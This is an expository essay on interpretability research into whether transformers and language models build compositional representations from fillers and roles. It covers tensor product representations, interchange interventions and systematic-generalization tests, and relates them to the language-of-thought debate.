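Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, studied a small transformer that had to learn a tiny language for each question. It might read that A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "A S D" means "pink red". The last example shows that S reverses the order, so "B S A" must mean "red blue". The network answered 98% of such questions correctly on 2,000 sets of definitions that were not in its training data, though some of the individual definitions may have been.

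Tang and his colleagues worked out how the network did this by disabling attention heads and tracing what each one passed on. In the example "A S D", the first colour in the answer is pink, which corresponds to D, the third symbol, so the network takes the third symbol in the question, A, and writes "red". The second colour in the example is red, which corresponds to the first symbol, so the network takes the first symbol in the question, B, and writes "blue". The network keeps track of positions separately from the colours that go with them, much as a sentence has a place for a subject whatever the subject is.

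Tang and colleagues tested this by swapping the position information for A and B. As predicted, the main head responsible for the output switched its attention from red to blue. But the swap did not fully control the words the network wrote, because other heads had a similar function. The researchers showed that one head used positions as they had described, but they would have to edit all the relevant heads together to show that the circuit fully explained the answers.

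### Looking for "or" and "not"

A network could bind names to values without having any logical symbols. Kang's *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a student thesis at Brown University, set out to look for such symbols in a language model. The model saw examples of coloured shapes and had to work out a rule, such as "blue or a circle". One planned experiment would have tested whether the model treats "yellow or a circle, but not both" as a single operation or builds it from simpler ones such as "and", "or" and "not". The thesis lists the results of this experiment as still to come.

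Kang ran preliminary tests of whether the model sorts objects by the same inner rule that it states in words. If it does, changing the inner rule should often change both how it sorts and the rule it states. Kang copied internal states from one run to another and found places where this changed how the model sorted an object, but the stated rule never changed along with the sorting. When Kang reversed the model's own answer about an object, the rule it then stated changed about 90% of the time, so the model may have been making up a rule to fit its answer. These results come from a small model that struggled to sort objects and explain itself at the same time, and the copying experiment had only one run for each rule. They are weak evidence about whether larger models have logical symbols.

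### Can a powerful enough method find anything?

Suppose that a layer only records the words of a sentence in order. A probe that is a large neural network could still learn enough English grammar from its training examples to find the subject and correctly classify it as plural. The probe's success would therefore not show that the layer had identified the subject.

Interventions test what the network does with its states, so they seem to avoid this problem. But to swap one part of a state, researchers first have to decide what its parts are, and activations are rarely divided neatly into parts. Researchers often train an alignment map, which turns the activations into a new list of numbers in which, they hope, each part has its own entries. They swap the entries for one part and turn the list back into activations. If the results match an algorithm's predictions, they can say that the algorithm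 describes the network at a higher level, a relation called causal abstraction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on the map, passing this test can be uninformative, because under some assumptions there is always a map that makes a network match any algorithm for the task it performs. The most important assumptions are that every layer has a different state for each input, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some state that would produce it. The map can then work like a codebook. Each state identifies an input, and the codebook lists what the algorithm would do with that input and which activations lead to that answer. Whoever made the codebook worked out these entries in advance, as the programmers of Block's machine did with its replies.

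Such a map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. Their language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they tested works out the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. With a flexible map, the interventions matched the algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A perfect match was therefore not evidence that a trained model used the algorithm.

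### Simple maps, controls and held-out cases

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. They can't learn such a codebook. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, and their success roughly tracked the model's performance on the task. Linear maps also matter because units work with weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use any information that a linear map can extract.

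But a network might represent some things in a more complicated way, and researchers who use only linear maps could miss them. More flexible maps can find structure that isn't there, which creates the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case, but say that they can't formally justify their preference. Some researchers therefore report how a probe's accuracy changes with its complexity, so that readers can see how much complexity a result depends on.

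Controls help show how much of a test's success comes from the method rather than the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving words random labels and training the same probe to predict them. If the probe learns these as easily as the real labels, it is powerful enough to memorize its examples, and its success with the real labels is little evidence about the network. Researchers can also run the whole test on an untrained network, as Sutter's team did, or try to fit an algorithm they have good reason to think the network doesn't use.

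Held-out cases are most useful when they change something the map shouldn't depend on. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that weren't in the training set. If a map had found where the model represents the order of names, it should have worked with new names too.

This objection hardly affects the experiment with Ann and the pie, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a whole state and didn't need a map to divide it. But because they didn't divide the state, their experiment is weaker evidence that it has parts. The partial swaps by Wu and colleagues are more relevant to that question, though they are more open to the objection because the researchers had to choose which directions to swap. They chose them with linear classifiers, which limits the danger that the method imposed the distinctions it found.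 The states for different numbers and letters also formed clearly separate clusters only as training went on, which we would expect if the network had learned those distinctions itself.

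## Can a network's vectors be rewritten as fillers in roles?

Wu and colleagues could change the number in a network's state without changing the variable that went with it, but they didn't try to describe the rest of that state. A more ambitious approach is to write an equation for the whole vector, replace the network's vector with the result, and see whether the network still gives the right answers. The equation has to encode who does what to whom, so it can't just add up word vectors.

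### Cats, dogs and word order

Let *cats* be (1, 0) and *dogs* be (0, 1). If we leave out the shared verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 1) + (1, 0), which is also (1, 1). The sum doesn't show which animals are chasing. The same problem arises for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and for "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

We could try adding a tag for each position, like the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found. This works if each word keeps its own vector. But if a network has to add the whole sentence into one vector, we can't tell which tag belongs to which word, because *cats* + *subject* + *dogs* + *object* equals *dogs* + *subject* + *cats* + *object*.

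Another solution is to have one vector for cats as subject and an unrelated vector for cats as object, so that the two sentences have different sums. But a network with 10,000 nouns and 20 positions would need 200,000 of these vectors, and nothing in them would show that the subject and the object are both cats. Frankland and Greene's brain scans did not rule out a similar arrangement in people, with separate symbols for the grandfather as kicker and as victim.

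In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying instead. Each word is a filler with its own vector, and each position is a role with its own vector. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role and arranges the results in a grid, or matrix. If *subject* is (1, 1) and *object* is (1, −1), then:

$$\text{cats} \otimes \text{subject} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs} \otimes \text{object} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

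Adding these two matrices gives "cats chase dogs". Doing the same with the roles exchanged gives "dogs chase cats", and the results differ:

$$\text{cats chase dogs} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can also recover the words from the matrices. To find the subject, we multiply each row, entry by entry, by half the subject vector, (½, ½), and add the products. In the first matrix, the top row gives ½ + ½ = 1 and the bottom row gives ½ − ½ = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for *cats*. The second matrix gives (0, 1), the vector for *dogs*.

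This works because multiplying the subject vector by half of itself gives 1, while multiplying the object vector by that same half vector gives 0, so whatever fills the object role disappears. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* explains that we can always find vectors that pick out one role in this way, provided that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If *subject* and *object* had the same vector, the sum would again ignore order.

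A tensor product representation is a sum of fillers multiplied by roles. To compare one with a real network's vector, researchers use a slightly more general formula:

$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the vector of the *i*th filler and *r*ᵢ is the vector of its role. *W* turns the matrix into a list of the right length by taking weighted sums of its entries, and *b* is a fixed list of numbers added at the end. *W* can stretch and rotate the arrangement of the vectors, so that a person looking at *E* couldn't tell that it encodes cats or subjects. A network could still use the structure, since its units compute weighted sums and can easily undo such changes.

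### Replacing the network's vectors

Smolensky devised these representations as a way to design networks. He also wondered whether networks might learn them unaided, but thought the learning methods of 1990 too weak to find out. He is one of the researchers who have now looked. Their method, called DISCOVER, is the basis of a preprint from August 2026 by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. It has four steps:

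1. Choose a role scheme, which is a guess about the positions that the network keeps track of.
2. Record the network's vectors for many inputs. Then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's results are as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
3. For inputs not used in the fitting, calculate *E* and put it where the network's own vector would have gone.
4. Let the rest of the network finish the task without further training, and count how often the whole answer is right.

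Their first example is a small network that reverses lists of letters. Its first half reads the letters one at a time and produces a single vector of 64 numbers. Its second half writes the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must contain both the letters and their order. The researchers tried five role schemes. For the list Q M Z C, the letter M gets these roles:

| Role scheme | Role of M |
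|---|---|
| Left to right | Second |
| Right to left | Third from last |
| Two-way | Second from the left and third from the right |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z |
| No order | Present, the same role as every other letter |

With two-way roles, the formula's vectors produced the correct list at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten trained copies of the network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense because the network has to write the last letter first. Left-to-right roles and the scheme without order did badly.

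These failures matter because of Sutter and colleagues' finding that a flexible enough map can make a network appear to follow any algorithm. This formula is much less flexible. With left-to-right roles, for example, its vectors have to obey the rule

$$E(\text{QMZ}) - E(\text{QS}) + E(\text{VS}) = E(\text{VMZ})$$

In other words, replacing Q with V at the start of a list must change the vector by the same amount, whatever letters follow. Nobody built the networks to follow such rules. The two-way scheme did better with 21 roles than the neighbour scheme did with 729, so having more roles to adjust isn't enough for success. For networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order makes no difference, the scheme without order worked reasonably well.

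### Earlier attempts

The first version of the method had mixed results. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, applied it to networks that copied lists of digits. Two-way roles best matched the networks that read from left to right, and only roles that were places in a tree matched the networks built around tree structures. None of the six schemes worked well for networks that read in both directions, though these also copied only 83% of lists correctly. The researchers then tested four models that other groups had trained on ordinary sentences. In most of these tests, a scheme that ignored word order matched nearly as well as any other.

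A bad match can also mean that the researchers guessed the wrong roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, therefore trained a second network to work out the roles. The network they studied turned commands such as "jump opposite left" into a series of actions with 98.47% accuracy. When they replaced this network's vectors with the formula's, the best scheme they had devised by hand gave the right actions only 44% of the time, while the learned roles gave them 94.83% of the time.

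### From lists to language models

In the 2026 experiments, McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of small network to copy lists, reverse them, or interleave them by taking letters alternately from the two ends. Two-way roles worked for all twelve combinations of network and task, with average accuracy above 0.99 for eleven of them and 0.973 for the other.

One of the four kinds of network was an ordinary transformer, which keeps a separate vector for each letter. It is a weak test of combination, because each vector may need to hold only one filler and its role. The researchers therefore also built a transformer whose second half could use only the vector at the first position, which forced the network to store the whole list in that vector. The figure of 0.973 comes from this harder case, on the reversal task.

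They then examined seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. All have public weights, which researchers need to see a model's internal vectors, and the largest has about 27 billion parameters. A language model has no single vector for a sentence, but its vector for the final period is a reasonable one to study, because these models read from left to right and the period is the first point where information about the whole sentence is available.

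To find out what a period's vector contained, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from it. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right and in order. Accuracy was perfect for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", usually above 85% for lists of three to five nouns, and usually above 50% for sentences with varied and more complicated grammar.

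The researchers then gave this network vectors from the formula instead of the real ones. With roles for subject, verb and object, it reconstructed every simple sentence. With two-way roles, it did about as well on lists as it had with the real vectors. It did much worse when each noun's role was the preceding noun, although that scheme had 301 roles instead of 12 and contained enough information to rebuild any of the lists.

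On the complicated sentences, the formula's vectors worked better than the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 0.71 with the real vectors and 0.96 with the formula's. The network that reconstructed the sentences was trained only on real vectors, so it must have learned to rely on something that the formula reproduces more cleanly than GPT-OSS does.

But these experiments don't show that the language models themselves use this structure, because a different network did the reconstructing. The researchers therefore did a more demanding experiment with GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks:

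- working out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3
- drawing conclusions from pairs of premises
- predicting the output of a short computer program
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing sentences from the past tense to the present
- turning statements into yes/no questions

This time they replaced GPT-OSS's vectors in all 25 layers for every word or symbol except those in the fixed instructions and worked examples at the start, whose vectors were the same for every question. GPT-OSS then had to write its answer using the formula's vectors.

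They assumed that each word's vector holds that word and all the words before it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" would hold *the*, *spy* and *helped*. The role of *spy* in that vector would combine the position of "spy" (subject noun) with that of "helped" (verb). Roles of this kind gave the best results on all six tasks. Average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own word did worse, so the vectors seem to combine information about several words.

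This is much stronger evidence than reconstructing sentences from periods, because GPT-OSS itself had to use the formula's vectors. However, the researchers compared how many answers each version got right, not whether they gave the same answers. GPT-OSS solved only 76% of the problems about premises, so the version with the formula's vectors could reach a similar score while making different mistakes. It would then be a less faithful copy than the small gap in scores suggests.

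### Changing one part

If a vector is a sum of fillers in roles, it should be possible to change one of them and keep the others. Take the matrix for "cats chase dogs", subtract *cats* ⊗ *subject* and add *dogs* ⊗ *subject*:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

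Multiplying the resulting matrix by half the subject vector gives *dogs*, and so does multiplying it by half the object vector, (½, −½), so the matrix now means that dogs chase dogs.

Soulos and colleagues introduced edits of this kind, and McCoy and colleagues tried them on real vectors. The researchers calculate the change from the formula, whereas an interchange intervention copies a state from another run of the network. The edit can change every number in the vector, so they don't need to find a particular group of units that holds the subject.

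The edits worked almost perfectly on the small networks. For GPT-OSS, the researchers tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. Some edits replaced one filler with another. For example, when GPT-OSS was given −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should make it answer −34 instead of −14. Edits like this succeeded 97.8% of the time. In the programming task, edits to which function the program called succeeded 95% of the time, and edits to which list it used succeeded 96% of the time.

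Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted *polite* as an adjective describing the object and added it as an adjective describing the subject. GPT-OSS had to put the sentence into the present tense. If the edit worked, it would write that the polite economists stop the tourists. Moving an adjective from object to subject worked 98% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase, such as "near the actor", worked 89.2% of the time.

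The researchers had assumed that the vectors of later words also contain information about each word, so they edited those too. When they edited only the word's own vector, replacing a filler still worked nearly as well, but changing a role worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector, and information about its position in the sentence across several words' vectors.

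Perhaps these edits only tell GPT-OSS that "polite" is now the second word, without affecting anything grammatical. To test this, the researchers used pairs of edits that move a word by the same distance but change the grammar in different ways:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

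In both cases "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth. If only these places mattered, each edit would also work on the other sentence. When the researchers swapped the edits, they never worked, while the matching edits always did. But for some sentences with relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", swapped edits worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other. The edits depend on grammar, but in some sentences they also seem to depend partly on word order.

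In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang Enyan and McCoy used the formula to predict the results of interchange interventions. They calculated how the model's state would differ for a second sentence, instead of running the model on that sentence and copying its state. In three language models, the calculated states had almost exactly the same effects as copied ones, with correlations above 0.999.

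### Real combinations or a long list?

Neither the substitutions nor the edits show that a network combines words with roles. The network could instead have unrelated vectors for cats as subject, cats as object, and so on. The formula could still fit them if its filler and role vectors had enough entries, because *W* could then assign any vector to each pair. The edits would also work, since we can subtract the vector for cats as subject and add the one for dogs as subject even if the vectors are unrelated.

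McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks combine fillers with roles by withholding some pairs when they fitted the formula. In the experiments with lists, for example, they left out every list that began with A, but included lists with A in other places and lists that began with other letters. If the network combines letters with places, the vector for A can be estimated from the first group of lists and the vector for first place from the second, and the formula can multiply them to get A in first place. But if the network has an unrelated vector for each pair, these lists give no information about the missing pair.

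A formula that had learned nothing about the missing pairs could still get some answers right by elimination. Take a list of six letters with three withheld pairs. The formula can put the other three letters in their places, which leaves three letters for three places. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange them, so a random guess is right one time in six. For *n* withheld pairs, the chance is

$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

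where *n*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. With one withheld pair the chance is 1, since the last letter must go in the last place, so success would show nothing. With two pairs it is 50%, with four about 4%, and with five less than 1%. The test therefore becomes informative only when an input contains several withheld pairs.

To check this reasoning, the researchers built two networks whose structure they knew. One represented lists by multiplying vectors for letters and places, and the other used a random vector for each pair of letter and place. Both copied lists almost perfectly, and the formula fitted both when no pairs were missing. When the researchers withheld pairs, the formula still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second.

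The formula was fitted without lists that begin with A, but the networks had been trained on such lists. So the test shows how a network represents combinations that may have been in its training data. It doesn't show whether the network can handle new combinations, which networks often handle badly.

The formula did much better than elimination for almost every small network, and for the periods in all seven language models, except in some of their first layers. For GPT-OSS, it did much better on five of the six tasks. The test penalized the formula for using more numbers than it needed for its filler and role vectors. This penalty was essential for the periods. In three language models, on inputs with five withheld pairs, the formula was never right without the penalty and was right between 86% and 90% of the time with it.

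The result depends heavily on the penalty because, without it, the formula can fit each pair separately without capturing what the pairs have in common. This dependence is less suspicious than it may look, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty with one set of withheld pairs and did the final test with another. A penalty can push the formula toward shared parts, but it can't make the formula predict unseen vectors correctly if the network's vectors have no such parts.

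One of the two exceptions was the ordinary transformer trained to interleave lists, for which the formula did no better than elimination would allow. This is puzzling because the formula had scored 1.0 for the same kind of network on the withheld pairs that the researchers used to choose the penalty. The failure might have more to do with the particular letters and places in the final test than with how the network represents lists in general.

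The other exception was arithmetic in GPT-OSS. While choosing the penalty, the researchers tested expressions with two withheld pairs, and the formula got only 43% right, slightly worse than elimination. The formula got at least 94% right on each of the other five tasks. GPT-OSS might represent a 3 at the start of a sum quite differently from a 3 at the end. Or the formula might have had too few digits to learn what they have in common, since there are only ten and the researchers withheld three from each place. Edits to numbers had worked 97.8% of the time on the same task, so successful edits don't guarantee success on this test.

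### How well do we know the roles?

The researchers supplied the roles themselves in all of the 2026 experiments so that they could study how networks represent structure without also having to discover which structure to look for. For GPT-OSS, they used their knowledge of grammar, logic and programming to decide which positions might matter. A good fit therefore shows only that their description is adequate, and a different description might fit equally well.

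A scheme that fits can also be richer than the network's own. Suppose a network records only how far each letter is from the left. Two-way roles will still fit it perfectly, because the formula can give the same vector to all roles with the same distance from the left, whatever their distance from the right. To find out exactly which roles a network uses, researchers would have to simplify a successful scheme until any further simplification made it fail. McCoy and colleagues didn't try this, since they wanted to know whether networks use roles at all.

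In complicated sentences, two-way positions fitted the vectors at periods much better than grammatical roles did. The researchers suspected this was because they had asked for the words in order, so they trained new networks to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence from the period's vector. Two-way positions still fitted better. These vectors may therefore be closer to a numbered list of words than to a sentence with a subject and an object. The evidence for grammatical roles comes mainly from GPT-OSS on the six tasks, especially from the exchanged edits.

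All the sentences came from templates with small vocabularies. The complicated ones used 80 nouns, 20 verbs and 10 adjectives. Ordinary writing contains idioms, ambiguous words and unfinished sentences, so it is much less clear what its fillers and roles would be.

Even for template sentences, the formula leaves out a good deal. Zhang Enyan and McCoy fitted it to sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", in which only the subject, verb and object changed. It accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of models designed to turn a sentence into one vector, but for three language models the figure was only given as more than 60%. Since only those three words varied, most of the remainder probably depends on how particular words combine, unless the fit was imperfect. For example, a linguist seeing a chef may add something to the vector that neither "linguist" nor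 "chef" adds separately, and a sum of independent parts would miss it.

McCoy is an author of both 2026 papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Among other researchers, Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah applied the first version of the method, with roles chosen by hand, to the language model BERT in 2019. In 2026 Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg proposed probes that read information about fillers and roles from transformers. Such probes test whether the information is present, which is a weaker claim than saying the formula can replace the whole vector.

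We also don't know how a network produces these vectors or uses them. Ordinary networks have no built-in step for computing the tensor product of a filler and a role, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the networks compute one. Several other ways of combining fillers and roles are special cases of the same formula, so we can't tell from a good fit which one a network has learned. To find out, researchers would have to trace how the network combines "cats" with its position as it reads the sentence, and how it recovers "cats" when it has to answer who did the chasing.

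## Do these findings show that a network has a language of thought?

Even if GPT-OSS's vectors are close to sums of fillers multiplied by roles, this wouldn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 case for inner sentences. They accepted that someone could build inner sentences out of units and weights, just as they thought nature had built them out of neurons. They compared a theory of how the mind is organized to the user's manual for a programming language, which lists the operations a programmer can use and leaves out the circuits. They allowed that networks might describe the mind's circuits, but denied that networks could replace the theory of how it is organized.

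Anyone who offers networks as a rival theory of the mind therefore faces a dilemma. If a network's representations have no parts, or its processes ignore them, it can't explain why thought is systematic. If the representations do have parts and the processes respond to them, the network is just a way to run a classical symbol system. A defender of networks has to show that they can be systematic without merely implementing such a system.

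### Can networks handle new combinations?

To test whether a network is systematic, researchers can train it themselves and leave certain combinations out of the training data. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network turns commands such as "walk twice" into actions. Some networks were trained on many longer commands about walking and running, but on "jump" only by itself. These networks almost always failed when "jump" appeared in a longer command. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published COGS, a test in which a network has to give the meanings of English sentences. Networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

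Later results are more mixed than these, which seemed to vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn. Millière and Buckner separate two abilities that the tests measure. Lexical generalization means putting a known word into a familiar structure, as with the hedgehog. Standard transformers now do this almost perfectly on artificial tests. Structural generalization means using a structure that the training data didn't contain. For example, a network might be trained on sentences in which prepositional phrases are attached only to objects, such as "Emma saw the cat on the mat", and then have to interpret "The cat on the mat slept". In 2022 Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller found that standard transformers failed such tests almost completely.

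Some of these failures seem to come from the tests. If phrases like "on the mat" attach only to objects in training, they also always come late in the sentence. The training data then fit both a rule about the noun and a rule about position, and a network that learns the wrong one fails. When researchers adjusted the training data to remove such coincidences without changing any sentence's meaning, standard transformers did much better. In another experiment, published in 2025 by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, the training text always put verbs right next to their subjects, but the models still chose the right verb form when many words came between the two.

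### Training a network on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claim to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages. For each language, the network saw a few examples and had to work out what new phrases meant. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing them and had to get good at learning from examples, which is called meta-learning.

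Lake and Baroni also gave one of these languages to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new phrases. For example, if "dax" means red, "lug" means blue and "lug fep" means three blues, then "dax fep" should mean three reds. People gave exactly the answer the rules required about 81% of the time, and the network about 82%. The network also made some typically human mistakes, such as giving one colour for every word, including "fep", but this resemblance is less impressive because its training had included mistakes of this kind.

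Critics say the network hasn't learned the rules. Millière and Buckner report that Goodale and Mascarenhas (2023) and Woydt and colleagues (2025) found that it failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, and on more repetitions than its training included. Its success also depended on which label was assigned to which meaning. This result seems the most damaging, because a rule for tripling colours should work equally well whether red is "dax" or "wif".

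The failure with repetitions is harder to judge because people also fail on sentences that are too complicated for them, which Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed to limits on memory and attention. Defenders of networks can give the same explanation if they show that a network handles more repetitions when it can write out its intermediate steps.

Even a perfect score would not show that the network's design guarantees systematicity. Lake and Baroni's languages were systematic, but someone could train the same transformer on unsystematic languages in which "dax fep" means three reds and "lug fep" means one yellow. The network's systematicity therefore comes from its training. Fodor and McLaughlin had already raised the same objection about networks that designers wire up by hand.

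Training is a better explanation than hand-wiring, though, because one general process produces the whole pattern. Russin and colleagues suggest that ordinary language models get similar training when they learn to predict text. A novel might introduce a strange name on one page and then use it in hundreds of new sentences, so a model that learns new words quickly will predict the text better.

Saying that training produced an ability doesn't tell us how the ability works. Lormand considers a similar appeal to evolution. Evolution might have given an insect four separate states, for warm food, cold food, warm water and cold water, but people have far too many thoughts, and their thoughts vary too much from person to person, for evolution to have supplied each one. At most it could have supplied a general mechanism for producing them. Training, too, could at most have supplied a general mechanism,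 and we would still have to ask whether that mechanism builds representations from parts.

### The right information and the wrong answer

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models contain with what they do. They tested twelve language models on three kinds of question:

- Does the adjective preserve an inference? If a runner set a new record, she set a record. But if the police arrested an alleged thief, they may not have arrested a thief.
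- Does the adjective carry over to a broader category? A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
- Does a compound name a kind of the thing it mentions? A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't.

The models' performance varied widely. LLaMA-2's score on the first task fell from 78 to 18 out of 100 after further training to follow instructions. A small version of Gemma 2 got 77% of the third task right, while a larger version got only 45%. Yet the models' internal states consistently carried information about the right answers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably have compositional representations but often fail to use them.

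Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. For the first two tasks, they trained probes to predict the right answer, and a probe could do well by learning that adjectives like "alleged" usually go with "no", without needing separate parts for "alleged" and "thief". The low scores are also hard to interpret. On the second task, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer to every question if the two answers were correct equally often. Such scores may show only that a model handled the prompt badly. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and Dhar and colleagues did not test whether the models used the information the probes found.

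### Structure without generalization

The experiments on GPT-OSS are much better evidence of compositional representations, so they make the same puzzle harder to resolve. If networks build their vectors from fillers and roles, it is unclear why a hedgehog in a new role should cause any trouble.

McCoy and colleagues answer with a thought experiment about word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word. Its vectors seemed to support a kind of arithmetic. Suppose that *man* is (1, 0), *woman* is (−1, 0) and *king* is (1, 2). Then:

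$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (1, 2) - (1, 0) + (-1, 0) = (-1, 2)$$

In a trained program, the result would be close to the vector for *queen*. The first number appears to encode sex and the second royalty, so the vectors have a compositional structure. Later researchers doubted that the arithmetic works this well, but McCoy and colleagues' argument requires only that such arithmetic be possible.

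Word2vec is a look-up table with a separate entry for each word, and training adjusts each entry to fit how people use that word. If "queen" never occurs in the training text, its entry keeps the random numbers it started with, say (0.3, −0.7). Someone who noticed the pattern could calculate that the entry ought to be (−1, 2), but word2vec doesn't do this calculation.

A network might likewise have well-structured vectors for all the combinations in its training data but no way of producing a good vector for a new one. The tests with withheld pairs don't rule this out, because the pairs were withheld only from the formula, not from the network. As when a person notices the pattern in word2vec's table, the formula's success in predicting the missing vectors shows that the pattern exists, but not that the network uses it to make new vectors.

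Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred structured representations from systematic abilities. This example shows that we can't simply infer systematic abilities from structured representations. Inner words explain someone's ability to have new thoughts only if she forms the thoughts by putting the words together. If the words are just a regularity among thoughts she acquired one at a time, they don't explain how she could have the next one. A network's failure with new combinations is therefore little evidence that its representations of familiar combinations lack structure.

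In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) argues that how a system processes its representations matters more than whether they are built from reusable parts, which is what critics usually say networks lack. A basic network learns many separate dispositions, so learning the right response to one kind of input does little to help it respond correctly to another. Shea contrasts this with computation that follows the same principle whatever the representations are about, as a photocopier copies any page. He thinks that human reasoning uses both kinds of computation and that concepts connect them.

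An experiment could show which stage of a network fails on new combinations. Researchers could train a network without any sentences in which "hedgehog" is an object, use the formula to calculate the missing vector, and substitute it for the one the network produces. If the network then gives the right answer, its later stages can handle the new combination and the problem is in how it builds the vector. If it still fails, the later stages probably work only on combinations that appeared in training.

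### Do the parts have to be present?

Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that a network could be systematic without having a language of thought. He distinguished two ways of making a whole out of parts. In a concatenative scheme, the whole contains its parts, as a printed sentence about Ann contains the word "Ann". In a nonconcatenative scheme, there are reliable ways to build the whole from the parts and to get the parts back, but the whole doesn't contain them. Van Gelder thought the language of thought hypothesis required concatenation, so a network that didn't use it would be a real alternative.

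Fodor and McLaughlin agreed with him about the commitment. Their argument against networks like van Gelder's was that if the parts of a representation aren't actually there, they can't cause anything, so no process can respond to them.

David Chalmers built a network that seems to show otherwise. One part compressed simple sentences into vectors. He then trained a second part to turn the vector for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", into the vector for its passive form without unpacking the sentence into words. The second part also worked on sentences that were not among its training pairs.

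The matrices for cats and dogs show how such a thing is possible. The subject role was (1, 1) and the object role was (1, −1), so changing the sign of the second number turns each role into the other. If we change the signs in the second column of the matrix for "cats chase dogs", we get the matrix for "dogs chase cats":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

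The same operation swaps subject and object for any pair of nouns without recovering either noun. It is sensitive to the structure of the sentence, and a network could carry it out with a few weights of 1 and −1. So a process can respond to parts that are recoverable but not literally present.

Aydede accepts that this might be possible but denies that it would help van Gelder. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical system as one whose complex representations get their meanings from their parts and how those parts are arranged, and whose processes respond to that structure. Neither condition restricts how the parts are stored. The arguments for a language of thought don't depend on how they are stored either, since they start from what people can think and infer. Aydede therefore concludes that a network that meets both conditions has a language of thought, even if it is a new and interesting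 kind.

In 1997, Aydede left open whether any network met the second condition. The edits to GPT-OSS, such as moving "polite" from the object to the subject, are better evidence than he had.

Lormand defends the language of thought differently. He requires representations to have literal parts and grants that a vector like van Gelder's has none, but he argues that a network has to regenerate the parts whenever it reasons. He imagines clerks in the head who write sentences on blackboards and store them as short codes to save space. The clerks have to expand the codes before they can draw a conclusion. Otherwise they would need a separate instruction for every code, such as one for finding the cup when it holds the coffee they want, and another for finding the hardware store when it has the tools they want.

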